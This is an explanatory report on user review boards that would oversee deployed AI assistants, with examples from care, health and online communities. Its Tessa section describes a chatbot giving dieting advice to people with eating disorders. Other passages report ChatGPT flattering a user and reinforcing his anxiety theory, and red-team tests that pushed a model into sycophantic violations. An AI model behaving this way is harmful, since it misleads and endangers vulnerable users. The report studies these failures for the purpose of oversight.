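# User representation and review boards for deployed AI assistants

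## What a user review board for an AI assistant would be

A user review board is a standing committee that examines how an AI assistant behaves once people are using it, and requests or orders changes. Its members represent the assistant's users, either through election or in some other way. "AI assistant" covers any conversational AI system used by the public or an organisation's clients, from a general chatbot on a phone to a service offered by a hospital or a city. The proposal responds to a fairly new situation in which people who are ill, old, disabled, very young, poor or in distress put their questions directly to such systems, often with no nurse, caseworker or other professional present. In 2026, 29% of patients used AI to look for medical information, up from 17% two years earlier, according to figures from the health policy organisation KFF in TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend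 grows, health systems choose to shape it*.

An assistant often involves two organisations, a developer that trains the underlying model and an operator that offers the assistant to users. One company can do both, but in care the roles are often separate. For example, Hartford Healthcare, an American health system, launched its PatientGPT in March 2026 with K Health, a clinical AI company. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that harm can arise from the model, its connection to other systems, local set-up or clinical oversight, with no single party clearly responsible. A patient who gets a bad answer may not know whom to complain to.

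### Members, evidence, timing and powers

Without a committee, much of the work of controlling an assistant falls to each user alone. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes this work among people who build or modify their own AI companions and so have more control than most users. One participant relied on an informal agreement that the agent would consult them, which worked only as long as the agent followed it. Another limited the agent to reading files, but only after it had damaged some. When corrections did not last, the main remedy left was to use the companion less. A care client who cannot change any settings presumably has even fewer options.

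A user review board would pool that work. Its members would be users or people whom users choose, and relatives or advocates might hold seats for users who cannot take part. Doctors and engineers could advise the board, but their expertise would not earn them a seat.

The committee would see evidence from many users at once. Its basic material would be incident reports, which record users' or relatives' accounts of something the assistant did wrong so that the committee can compare them. It might also see samples of conversations, test results and a log of changes to the system. Looking across users matters because some faults do not show up in any one conversation. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from automated investment advice, where each recommendation met the suitability rules but the platform's default settings and choice of funds worked against its customers overall. Something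 similar could happen with benefit advice if an assistant answered every question correctly but rarely mentioned an allowance that many of its users could claim.

The committee would start work after the assistant's release and continue while it is in use. By contrast, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) finds that methodological research on "participatory", "pluralistic" or "collective" AI deals almost exclusively with development and rarely considers what the public might do after release. The paper draws on political theory to argue that consent to being governed is an ongoing process, so people need a way to raise problems together for as long as the system is in use. There is also a practical argument for continued review, because a committee that approved an assistant once would know little about how it behaved months later. Yang and colleagues warn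 of "silent failure", in which a clinical system keeps running normally but becomes less useful because the patients, data or working routines around it have changed.

The committee's powers are the least settled part. They could range from advisory power, the right to give an opinion that the operator or developer may ignore, to a consent right, under which a decision takes effect only if the committee, or an arbiter in its place, agrees. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies to AI developers the kind of duty that a trustee owes to a beneficiary, and derives four measures from it: independent review of training and testing against users' interests, advance notice of material changes, reasons in terms that matter to users, and a reasonable transition period. The paper addresses these measures to developers and does not propose a committee to claim them, but they would make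 a plausible first list of demands for one.

A demand also has to reach someone who can carry it out. Yang and colleagues propose that no clinical AI system go into use without a document naming who is responsible for each stage, including who has the authority to suspend it. That name may matter more to a user committee than any formal right, since a right of consent is of little use to a committee that doesn't know who can switch the assistant off.

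### An invented example: the care association

Later sections return to the following invented case. A care association looks after 2,000 clients who live at home. It gives each of them an assistant that issues reminders, answers questions about benefits and offers some companionship. The association is the operator, and the assistant runs on a model trained by another company, the developer. Clients have about 10,000 conversations a week with the assistant, roughly five each. A user committee with nine seats reviews how the assistant behaves.

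The assistant that clients experience as one voice has several parts. The model is the trained system that writes each reply. Before every conversation, it receives the operator's standing instructions, in which the association might tell it to use short sentences and never to recommend a dose. Separate safety filters check what goes in and out, and might replace a reply about self-harm with a helpline number. The document store holds texts the assistant can consult, such as benefit rules and the association's own leaflets. Memory consists of notes about a client saved from earlier conversations, such as a daughter's name or a regular Tuesday appointment.

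The division matters because the same bad answer can have different causes. If the assistant tells a client that she does not qualify for a housing allowance, the model may have made up the rule, the document store may hold last year's leaflet, or the memory may contain a wrong note about her income. The association can replace a leaflet on its own, but it cannot retrain the model.

### Who counts as vulnerable

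A vulnerable user is more exposed to harm, or less able to notice or contest it, because of their condition, situation or dependence on the operator. This definition adapts a classification by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, from their collection *Vulnerability* (2014). In their terms, *inherent* vulnerability comes from the body and from ordinary human dependence, as in infancy, illness or old age. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as losing a job or a partner. *Pathogenic* vulnerability is situational vulnerability that arises from abusive relationships, injustice, or an intervention meant to help that made things worse.

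In the care association, a client with early dementia may forget what the assistant told him about his tablets on Tuesday, so he cannot notice if it gives a conflicting answer on Wednesday. A client whose husband has just died may be unable to check an answer about her pension this week, though she normally could. A third client notices the mistakes but keeps quiet because the association that runs the assistant also decides how many hours of home help he gets.

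That last case is awkward for the proposal because the association itself makes the client reluctant to complain, and it would probably also pay for the committee, house it and supply its documents. A committee could reduce this kind of vulnerability by giving the client someone else to tell, but it could also make the client more vulnerable if the association cited the committee's existence as proof that nobody had a problem.

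The classification is also a reason not to treat "vulnerable users" as a fixed group. The widow was not vulnerable in this sense a month ago and may not be in a year. Selecting users by age and diagnosis would identify the client with dementia but miss the other two.

### How it differs from similar bodies

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, distinguish two roles that writing about patients and clinical AI often conflates. Patients can be "design informants", who help shape what a system is for, or "governance stakeholders", who help oversee how it operates once it is in use. They find that most guidance is about design. Members of a user review board would be governance stakeholders.

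Co-design is the clearest case of users informing a design. For *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held online workshops with 32 young people about Mia, a mental health chatbot originally built for professionals. Some participants tried to break it with vague or difficult problems and with messages in other languages. Participants also asked for an introduction explaining what Mia does, how it reasons and what happens to their data, and the researchers revised the interface in response. A user review board would then check whether people who have read that introduction still misunderstand what Mia tells them.

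Public consultations are also temporary, and they tend to take place before there is any conduct to review. Participants in Meta's Community Forum, for example, considered questions such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). A standing body of citizens would last longer but might not represent users any better. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving two-year terms, who would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. The council's members would represent the country, including people who never use an assistant, and they would choose general rules rather than review what a particular assistant did to particular people.

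A user review board differs from expert councils and ethics committees in whom its members speak for. Members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI serve because of their expertise. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which does not specify who sits on it or require users to choose them. Whether users choose a body's members also does not determine how much power it has. Of Schuett's examples, Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leadership, while Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, though these concern content on Facebook and Instagram.

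In health care, staff committees are easy to confuse with user representation because staff use many of the tools themselves. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic shape AI investments and tool design. A nurse may well notice that an assistant frightens patients, but her interests differ from theirs on some points, such as whether the assistant should pass more calls to a nurse.

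Finally, a technical audit is a procedure, not a body of representatives. Auditors measure a system against criteria that someone has already set. The AI Care Standard, a set of guidelines for AI that communicates with patients, includes questions that health organisations can use to assess their own tools. According to TechTarget's *Standard for AI-based patient communication launches*, its developers drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders in health systems, policy, safety, patient experience and AI. The group behind the standard includes Patients for Patient Safety US, but the other named members come mostly from health systems and companies. Suppose an audit found that the care association's assistant gets one benefit question in 25 wrong. Someone would still have to decide whether that error rate is acceptable to clients, and whether to fix it before fixing the reminders that arrive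 an hour late. A user review board would make that kind of judgement, ideally using the audit's findings.

### What exists today

As of October 2026, no user-elected committee appears to have power over a general-purpose assistant. The English-language literature describes none, but a client council at a Dutch or German care organisation could have taken on this job without anyone writing about it in English.

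The closest thing to a user review board for an AI assistant is Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, which began in autumn 2024 with volunteers from the hospital's patient partnership programme. Members receive basic AI training and are paid for their time. For each proposed use of AI, the ethics team writes a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, what is known about how well it works and how it might affect patients and staff. Four members then discuss it on a moderated video call, and the whole panel can suggest revisions to the draft report. The panel's page lists 10 members and group meetings every couple of months, while Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports 14 members and monthly meetings.

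The panel fits the definition above in being standing, trained and made up of patients, but it differs on the other points. The hospital recruited the members, and no patients voted for them. The panel's recommendations go to health system leaders, who are free to decide otherwise. The lab assesses uses "being proposed for implementation", according to Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, so the panel mostly works before release. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, conclude from the experience that involving patients is feasible and valuable, and Mello adds that it has not delayed the assessments. These reports call for some caution because they come from people who run the panel or have sat on it, but they make it hard to claim that patients cannot do the work at all.

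In Britain, the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare also has a committee where patients and professionals review proposals for health care AI. The professionals are clinicians, data protection experts and scientists. The committee had been reviewing proposals for four years when two of its patient members described it in a guest post for Understanding Patient Data.

Recommendations go further than practice. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published frameworks, reports that the frameworks share recommendations for a governance committee that includes patients and for stakeholder involvement in deployment and monitoring. The US National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct for AI also calls for oversight teams with patient representatives, according to *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*. Neither recommendation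 calls for an elected committee, and one patient among a dozen specialists is very different from nine clients with their own committee. *Towards a Multi-Stakeholder process for developing responsible AI governance in consumer health* comes closer in spirit by proposing a Health AI Consumer Consortium to represent patients. The proposal grew out of a four-month process with nearly 200 participants.

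Tian and colleagues studied a hospital in the Chinese province of Hebei that built a chatbot to ask patients about their symptoms before they see a doctor. Patients completed more than 24,000 conversations with it across five outpatient departments. When clinicians became unsure how much weight to give a different AI tool, which recommends cancer treatments, the hospital suspended that tool until administrators had clarified who was responsible for what. Patients had no formal role in governance through which to raise their own doubts about the chatbot. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the hospital setting up lines of responsibility before patient participation, though they accept that other health systems have built both together. They argue more generally that unless a body inside the organisation has the duty and the means to act on patients' views, participation will be "consultative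 rather than consequential". Their evidence comes from one hospital, and members of the research team helped to document the process they were studying.

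## What is lost when no person stands between the assistant and the user

In the invented care association, a home helper visits one client every Tuesday to do his shopping. She notices that he has lost weight and rings his daughter about it. She also explains a letter about his housing allowance, accepts a form that was due on Friday and listens to his complaints about the weekend staff. If she makes a mistake, he and her manager both know her name. The association's assistant can take over the reminders and the questions about benefits, but it is unclear who would do the other things she does for him.

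A human helper, such as a nurse, caseworker or helpline worker, stands between an institution and the person it serves. Besides delivering a service, helpers notice changes, explain rules, make exceptions, receive complaints, alert others and answer for their mistakes. An AI assistant performs some of these functions, imitates others and does not perform the rest.

### Which functions an assistant keeps

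An assistant is probably best at translating rules. It can explain a benefit rule in short sentences, in the client's first language, at any hour and as often as he asks. Like a human helper, it will sometimes get the rule wrong.

The evidence on whether assistants notice a user's distress is mixed. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations in which a user discloses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's lines and settled the criteria for a good reply. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, though the weakest met only about 20%. The models were tested only on recognising a crisis from text, whereas the helper saw the client's weight loss without the client mentioning it.

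The models did worse at acting on what they had recognised. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which relays a report in TIME, overstates this as a failure to direct people to help in about 35% of test dialogues. Only 5.5% of the conversations with a missed step offered no route to a person at any point. The test also left out the alert systems that companies build around their models, and a panel of three AI models did the scoring. Still, even a perfect reply in this test only tells the user whom to contact, whereas a human helper can make the call herself.

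A person's ability to make exceptions is harder to replace. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws on Michael Lipsky and Bernardo Zacka, two scholars of front-line public service, to explain that officials need discretion because public policies have ambiguous and conflicting goals and rigid rules cannot anticipate every situation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes what Alkhatib and Bernstein call "street-level algorithms", which make illogical decisions in novel cases, offer no recourse, and cannot be corrected until new data arrives. A conversational assistant handles unusual cases better, at least in conversation. But it can acknowledge that the client had a good reason for missing Friday's deadline and still have no authority to accept the form.

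Receiving complaints is the function that an assistant imitates most convincingly. It will apologise, and the client may well think that he has complained, but whether anyone at the association reads his words depends on what the association has set up. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), a study of residents' views of a chatbot for a city's 311 non-emergency line, recommends including a way to escalate cases to a person. It also argues that conversations with officials create connections between citizens and their government, and that a chatbot reduces these connections to transactions.

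When an assistant makes a mistake, nobody can hold it to account and dismiss it. The operator or the developer has to answer for the mistake, though the user may not be able to tell which.

Indiana's welfare system gives a rough idea of what is lost when caseworkers are removed. In the 2000s the state hired IBM to move applications for food assistance, cash aid and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from local caseworkers to websites and call centres. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash aid and 4% in Medicaid, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. The institute attributes the falls to too little personal help from caseworkers, less tolerance of errors in forms, and delays and glitches at overwhelmed call centres. Wu, in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found that among people leaving the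 programmes, the needier lost out, and that much of the Medicaid decline outlasted IBM's system.

Matt Pierce, a state representative, told Eubanks (2013) that caseworkers "try to understand the root causes of problems people are facing". The figures cannot isolate the value of that work because, as Wu describes in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, the new system also came with a zero-tolerance policy for errors and made people resubmit all their documents. Caseworkers could have adopted the same policy. An assistant can also now explain a letter, which a web form of that period could not.

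### Tessa

The best-known case of a chatbot replacing people in care happened three years ago at the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had run a helpline for more than 20 years. Six paid employees oversaw about 200 volunteers, who dealt with nearly 70,000 people in a year, according to Fortune (2023). Callers often asked whether they had reached a person or a robot. Abbie Harper, who worked there, told Wells (2023) that nobody hung up after learning it was a person.

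In March 2023 NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers by email that the helpline would close and that NEDA would turn to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa". NEDA cited growing legal liability and waits of a week or more. CBS News reported that the decision also followed a vote by helpline staff to unionise. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), the workers accused NEDA of union busting, which it denied. Thompson later said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions, which is hard to reconcile with her email.

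Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Researchers had built Tessa to choose from a limited set of prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the software, added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

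The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity and had screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Cass said the wording came from the prewritten script, but the researchers denied writing it. According to Cass, NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident Cass meant.

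In late May, Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa, NEDA's chatbot. She had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood and worked as a consultant in the field. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. To her, this sounded like what Weight Watchers had told her when she was ten. After she posted about it on social media, NEDA at first dismissed her claims and later deleted its denial, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots. The chatbot had also failed to respond to "I hate my body" when Gizmodo tried it shortly before.

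A current model would probably handle that last message better, but the organisational failure is less outdated. The charity that offered the service apparently did not know that the software could write its own answers, and even after two earlier problems, it took an outsider with a following to get the software switched off.

### The argument from absence

The case for a user committee rests on an argument that runs roughly like this:

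1. When care goes wrong, accountability runs through people whom the user can identify.
2. Someone who uses an assistant alone no longer deals with such people.
3. A single user often cannot see a harm that builds slowly or that many users share.
4. So some collective body has to notice such harms and complain about them.

Identifiable people matter, but organisations also answer to legislatures and courts. Indiana's government broke its contract with IBM while facing a bill that would have put a caseworker in every township office. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a Californian court has combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. These routes are slow, and people mostly take them after something terrible has happened. A client whose reminders arrive an hour late will not go to court over it, but he would have mentioned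 it to the helper.

An assistant can only replace a person who was there before. NEDA's callers lost a helpline, but many other users had nobody to lose. Gilbert's *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms* notes that in England only about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support. Those who had done so in the past month were also 50% more likely than others to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have turned to family, but no more likely to have seen a professional. These users don't seem to be abandoning human company for a machine, although a single survey cannot show what they would have done without the chatbot. The claim that users lose an intermediary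 is safest where an operator withdraws its staff. Elsewhere there may have been no intermediary to lose, but the user still has nobody to notice a fault.

Gilbert, who has worked on patient empowerment for forty years, describes an experience that supports the claim that a user may not see the harm. He asked ChatGPT whether his symptoms could come from cutting down an anti-anxiety medicine, and got a useful answer. Over the following weeks he returned more and more often for reassurance, and ChatGPT praised his courage and reinforced his theory about eye movements and anxiety. Eventually he felt that something was wrong and sent the exchange to his therapist, who told him to stop. He needed a second person to confirm his suspicion, and most people who use an assistant alone have no therapist to ask.

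*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies finding that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and rate favourably even conversations that leave their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. An operator that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore miss this harm or even reward it. Rein and colleagues report 20 conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately pushed one model towards failure. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. This shows that violations can occur over a long exchange, but not how often they do.

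Maxwell and Ostroff each quickly saw what was wrong with Tessa, but both worked in the field. Someone in the middle of an eating disorder might have taken the calorie target as the help she had come for.

The argument's conclusion goes too far. No committee found the fault in Tessa, and one that met monthly would have been slower than Maxwell's posts. A committee could have been useful earlier, since there were three separate problems within eight months, and NEDA and Cass later could not agree on the list. A body that kept its own incident reports, which a later section discusses, might have asked in October what else the software could say. But a regulator or a good complaints office could do that too, so the argument supports having some such body without showing that users must sit on it. A better reason to include users is that it took someone with Maxwell's history to notice a problem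 with advice that, as she said, "might sound benign to the general listener".

### Routes back to a person

Developers have since begun to build ways for the assistant to bring in another person. OpenAI announced the most developed one in February 2026 and began rolling it out in May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but doesn't include a transcript.

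This restores part of the alerting function, with a human judgement in the middle, for users who have switched it on. It is unknown how many have. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor several other users had heard of the feature from ChatGPT. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either, and when she asked, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice mode. OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" but gave no figures.

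Some of the people the idea is meant for support it. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that members of her organisation's peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts, said in focus groups that they would like to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that the idea would reach people who have never told anyone, since they often believe they are a burden to others.

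Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that parents can also receive alerts about a linked teenager's ChatGPT account, and that Meta has announced alerts to parents about certain repeated searches on Instagram. Some people have contacted Crisis Text Line, an American support service, after learning of it from a chatbot, but its representative told TIME that how an AI should hand someone over responsibly is still an open question.

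All of these routes are for emergencies, most of them involving self-harm. The care association's client with dementia, who gets conflicting answers about his tablets, would not trigger any of them.

### What people do badly

The assistant should be compared with real human services, not with an ideal nurse. People staffed NEDA's helpline, and by NEDA's account some callers waited a week or longer for information. People can also use their discretion in the wrong cases. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), a study of homelessness services, found that caseworkers were very consistent but mostly used their discretion for people who were comparatively less vulnerable. Amsterdam's caseworkers also made errors, which a later section compares with an algorithm's.

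People also hide things from one another. In a survey of 1,011 adults who had been through a mental health or substance use crisis, 90% said they had pretended to be fine when someone asked, and about a third of those who used a chatbot in the crisis said it had encouraged them to seek professional help. ConsumerAffairs' *41% of Gen Z turn to AI chatbots for support* reports these figures from Bridges Sober Living, which has an interest in the subject, so they deserve some caution. Gilbert says more carefully that people may disclose more to a machine because they are less afraid of being judged. This could be an advantage for the client who depends on the association for his hours of home help, provided he trusts the association not to read everything.

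Sophie Rottenberg's case, reported in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), is the hardest for either side. She was 29 and had a human therapist, attentive parents and a close friend, but none of them knew she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT over months, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. It recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called. She died in February 2025. That none of the people around her noticed counts against any simple faith in human intermediaries. But ChatGPT, the only one she had told, had no way to bring in anyone else. Her mother believes that talking to it kept her from confiding in people, which may be true but can't be checked.

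### What a committee could take over

Seeing patterns is the function a committee could restore most fully, and it might do better than the helper, who knows the dozen clients on her round but not the other 1,988. It could also carry complaints, which members could raise without naming the client. With rules and exceptions, it could do about half the job. It could ask for a clearer explanation of the housing allowance or a week's grace on late forms for everyone, but it could not accept one man's late form. It could press the association and the developer to name a person who answers for the assistant, but it could not take on that role itself.

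The committee cannot notice that a particular client has lost weight, and it cannot ring his daughter. If another client tells the assistant at eleven on a Saturday night that she wants to die, the nine members will be at home, and they should not be reading her conversation as it happens. She needs someone on duty, and the committee can ask months in advance who that will be, how many clients have a contact on file, and whether anybody has tried the number on a Saturday night.

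## How users could choose their representatives

The care association's committee has nine seats. Suppose it reports that clients find the assistant's evening reminders patronising. The association's manager can answer that only the nine members do. Whether the committee has a good reply depends largely on how its members were chosen.

Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished several things that people mean when they call someone a representative. People may have authorised her to speak for them, usually in an election. She may be accountable to them, so that they can question her and replace her. She may resemble them in circumstances and experience. Or she may act in their interests while staying responsive to what they want, which Pitkin considered the core of representation. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a client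 who wins an election might never speak to another client again, and a retired home helper might serve all the clients well although nobody chose her.

Michael Saward observes in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that people often claim to speak for others, whether or not anyone voted for them. Someone makes the claim, an audience hears it, and the people it concerns can accept, dispute or ignore it. Saward considers a claim provisionally legitimate as long as those people accept it and could have refused it. By this standard, a client who has never heard of the committee has not accepted its claim to represent them.

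### Grounds for claiming a seat

An elected member can claim to represent users because voters authorised her to do so and, if elections recur, can hold her accountable. Her claim is strongest when the voters are the assistant's users, know something about the candidates and get regular chances to remove them. It is weaker when few people vote, when an organised minority wins most of the seats, or when she is not allowed to tell her voters what she has learned.

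Selection by lottery, or sortition, gives every user the same chance of a seat, and quotas can make the group match the users in age or disability. Nobody has to campaign, which suits people who would never put themselves forward. The group's claim to represent users rests on its resemblance to them, and that claim fails if most of the people invited decline. Pitkin also objected that people can answer for what they do but not for what they are. A member chosen by lottery has made no promises, and the other users cannot remove her.

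An operator can also appoint members, as Stanford's hospital did for its patient panel. This is quick and lets the operator look for particular experience. But in Pitkin's terms, the operator, rather than users, authorises these members, so their claim to represent users has to rest on what they do. Appointment is reasonable if the operator publishes its selection criteria and cannot remove members for criticising it. If it can remove critics, users have little reason to trust the remaining members.

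Nomination by an advocacy group could suit clients who are unlikely to stand for election. An Alzheimer's charity, for example, might name someone to speak for clients with dementia. The charity would have a good claim to represent them if it had people with dementia among its members, consulted them and could recall its nominee, but a poor one if it had its own interest in the assistant. NEDA existed to help people with eating disorders, but it also operated the chatbot Tessa, and it at first dismissed the complaint that led to Tessa's withdrawal.

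Sharon Maxwell, who made that complaint, had appointed herself. Her complaint still had value because anyone could check it against her screenshots. Self-appointment is a much weaker basis for choosing between users' interests. Maxwell could show that Tessa had set her a calorie target, but she could not have said whether other users would give up some privacy for faster help in a crisis.

### EVE Online's elected players

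Online services have tried elections more than care organisations have, and the richest case comes from the science-fiction computer game *EVE Online*. By 2013, roughly half a million people traded, fought and formed alliances in the game. Its developer, CCP Games, set up the Council of Stellar Management in 2008 to represent players' interests to the people who develop the game, after players accused CCP staff of favouring one alliance. *"Democracy" in a Virtual World* (Ireland, 2013) quotes CCP's chief executive comparing EVE to a nation accused of corruption, which needs "robust institutions and oversight" to keep its people's confidence.

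The first election filled nine seats. Candidates had to disclose their real names because the winners would travel to Iceland, and CCP could not guarantee that their details would stay private during the trip. CCP Games' *Council of Stellar Management* reports that 24,651 of 222,422 eligible voters took part, a turnout of 11.08%. Players with accounts at least two years old made up 29% of the electorate but 40% of the voters. The nine winners received between 706 and 2,436 votes each and 12,678 in total, so fewer than 6% of eligible voters had voted for a winner. Egan's *Election results from EVE Online's second Council of Stellar Management* reports that turnout fell to 8.61% in the second election and that all four members who stood again won.

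CCP considered the topics the council raised despite low voter turnout. Slashdot's *CCP Speaks On Player-Elected Advisors For EVE Online* (2009) reports that a CCP employee counted 128 such topics in 2009. The company refused nine and either added the other 119 to its backlog or gave them higher priority there. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many topics led to changes in the game.

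The New Republic's *An Online Virtual World Tried to Build Democracy, and Things Got Complicated* describes how the council worked by 2013, when it had 14 seats. Every six months CCP flew the members to Reykjavik for three days, told them about planned features and let them object. CCP published minutes so voters could check whether members kept their promises. CCP had the final say, and Robert Woodhead, who had won a seat five times, described the role as "an advocate, not a legislator".

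The council was most visible in 2011, when players rioted inside the game over the sale of virtual goods for real money, including a $70 monocle. CCP called the council to an emergency meeting, and CCP's senior PR officer later cited this as proof that the system works. The episode might equally suggest that the council had most influence once angry customers were threatening to leave. Care clients who depend on their association for help at home cannot threaten to leave so easily.

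Members sign non-disclosure agreements because they hear about changes before other players do. In 2009 one member, Adam Ridgway, bought items worth thousands of dollars before a change that would raise their value, and then stepped down. CCP watches members' dealings for this reason. Members of a committee for an AI assistant would have fewer chances to profit, but they would see private conversations and unfixed faults. If they could tell voters nothing about what they saw, voters would have little to judge them on at the next election. Publishing minutes with the personal details removed would help.

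EVE's alliances also learned to organise their votes. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) attributes several seats to organised voting by alliances from the game's lawless outer regions, where groups of players fight over territory. In the following election, the first-placed candidate received 10,058 votes and the last of the 14 winners received 1,282, according to CCP Games. The pattern persisted in 2021, when seven of the ten winners came from the large alliance blocs, according to nosygamer's *Council Of Stellar Management 16 Election Results* (2021). These voters are real users and broke no rules by organising, but a newcomer who mines in the policed part of the game has different problems and no one organising votes for her.

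CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) announced the results of the council's twentieth election, which had 55 candidates and 49,870 voters, the second-highest number of voters ever. The company now picks two members from the candidates who finished between 11th and 20th, to fill gaps in expertise. Every account that votes receives a free in-game item, so the number of voters partly reflects the item's appeal.

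Some of this would work badly in care. A gamer risks little by standing under their real name, but a care client who stood would be telling her neighbours that she needs care. Campaigning also takes energy and favours people whom others already know. Schwitter (2026), in *From Meetups to Adminship*, studied the German-language Wikipedia, whose editors elect the administrators who enforce its rules. Candidates who had attended offline meetings were substantially more likely to win, though the link weakened over the years. Administrators are not user representatives, but a client who goes to the association's day centre would probably have the same advantage over one who never leaves her flat.

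### Facebook's votes and LiveJournal's advisers

Facebook's users voted on documents rather than representatives, so its experiment provides little evidence about how elected members behave. It does show how a company can use a turnout rule to limit when a vote binds it. Facebook had said that a vote would be binding only if 30% of users took part.

In 2009 Facebook users voted on whether to keep the site's old terms or adopt a new version. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* puts turnout at 0.32% of about 200 million users, with roughly three-quarters of voters preferring the new documents. Turnout was nearly 100 times lower than the minimum required, but Facebook said it would ignore the minimum this time and treat the result as valid.

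Schrage, then a Facebook vice president, reports in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 668,872 people voted in 2012 and that 589,141 of them, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. Schrage adds that this turnout was less than 1% of more than a billion users, despite emails and notices in their news feeds. Because turnout missed the threshold, Facebook treated the vote as advisory and adopted its changes, which included abolishing voting.

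So Facebook waived the rule when voters supported the documents it had proposed, and applied it when they did not. The company had some justification, since a fraction of 1% of users is a weak basis for binding a service that a billion people use, and those voters were surely not typical. But to reach 30%, the organisers would have needed about 450 times as many votes. The question was also unappealing. The Los Angeles Times estimated that in 2009 it took an hour just to work out how the two sets of terms differed, so users who did not vote were not necessarily content to let Facebook decide.

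In March 2008, the blogging site LiveJournal announced in *The 100th day* that users would elect two members of a new advisory board. The company had already named four others itself. Before the elections, LiveJournal's owner stopped offering new users free accounts without advertising. Users called a one-day strike, which Global Voices covered. The board would only have given advice, and even there the two elected members could not have outvoted the appointed members, who numbered at least four.

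### Elections in prison

Gamers and bloggers are a poor guide to care clients because most are comfortable online and all of them can leave. Prisoners are a better comparison in one respect because, like care clients, they depend on the organisation they might want to criticise. User Voice, a British charity largely staffed by people with convictions, has run elected councils in English prisons since 2009. Schmidt (2020) studied three of these councils in *Democratising Democracy*, using fieldwork and 112 interviews with prisoners, staff and the charity's employees.

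The charity's workers first spend several months asking prisoners and staff what needs to change. They then group the answers into "parties" with names such as resettlement or diversity, and each party writes a manifesto. Prisoners vote for a party rather than a person, which is meant to avoid favouritism. Each party has a colour that appears on its members' T-shirts and on the ballot paper, so people who cannot read can vote without telling anyone. Parties win seats in proportion to their share of the vote. Party members choose the representatives, usually 15 to 20 in all, who attend the monthly meeting with the governor. These representatives bring worked-out proposals, and the governor has to explain any refusal.

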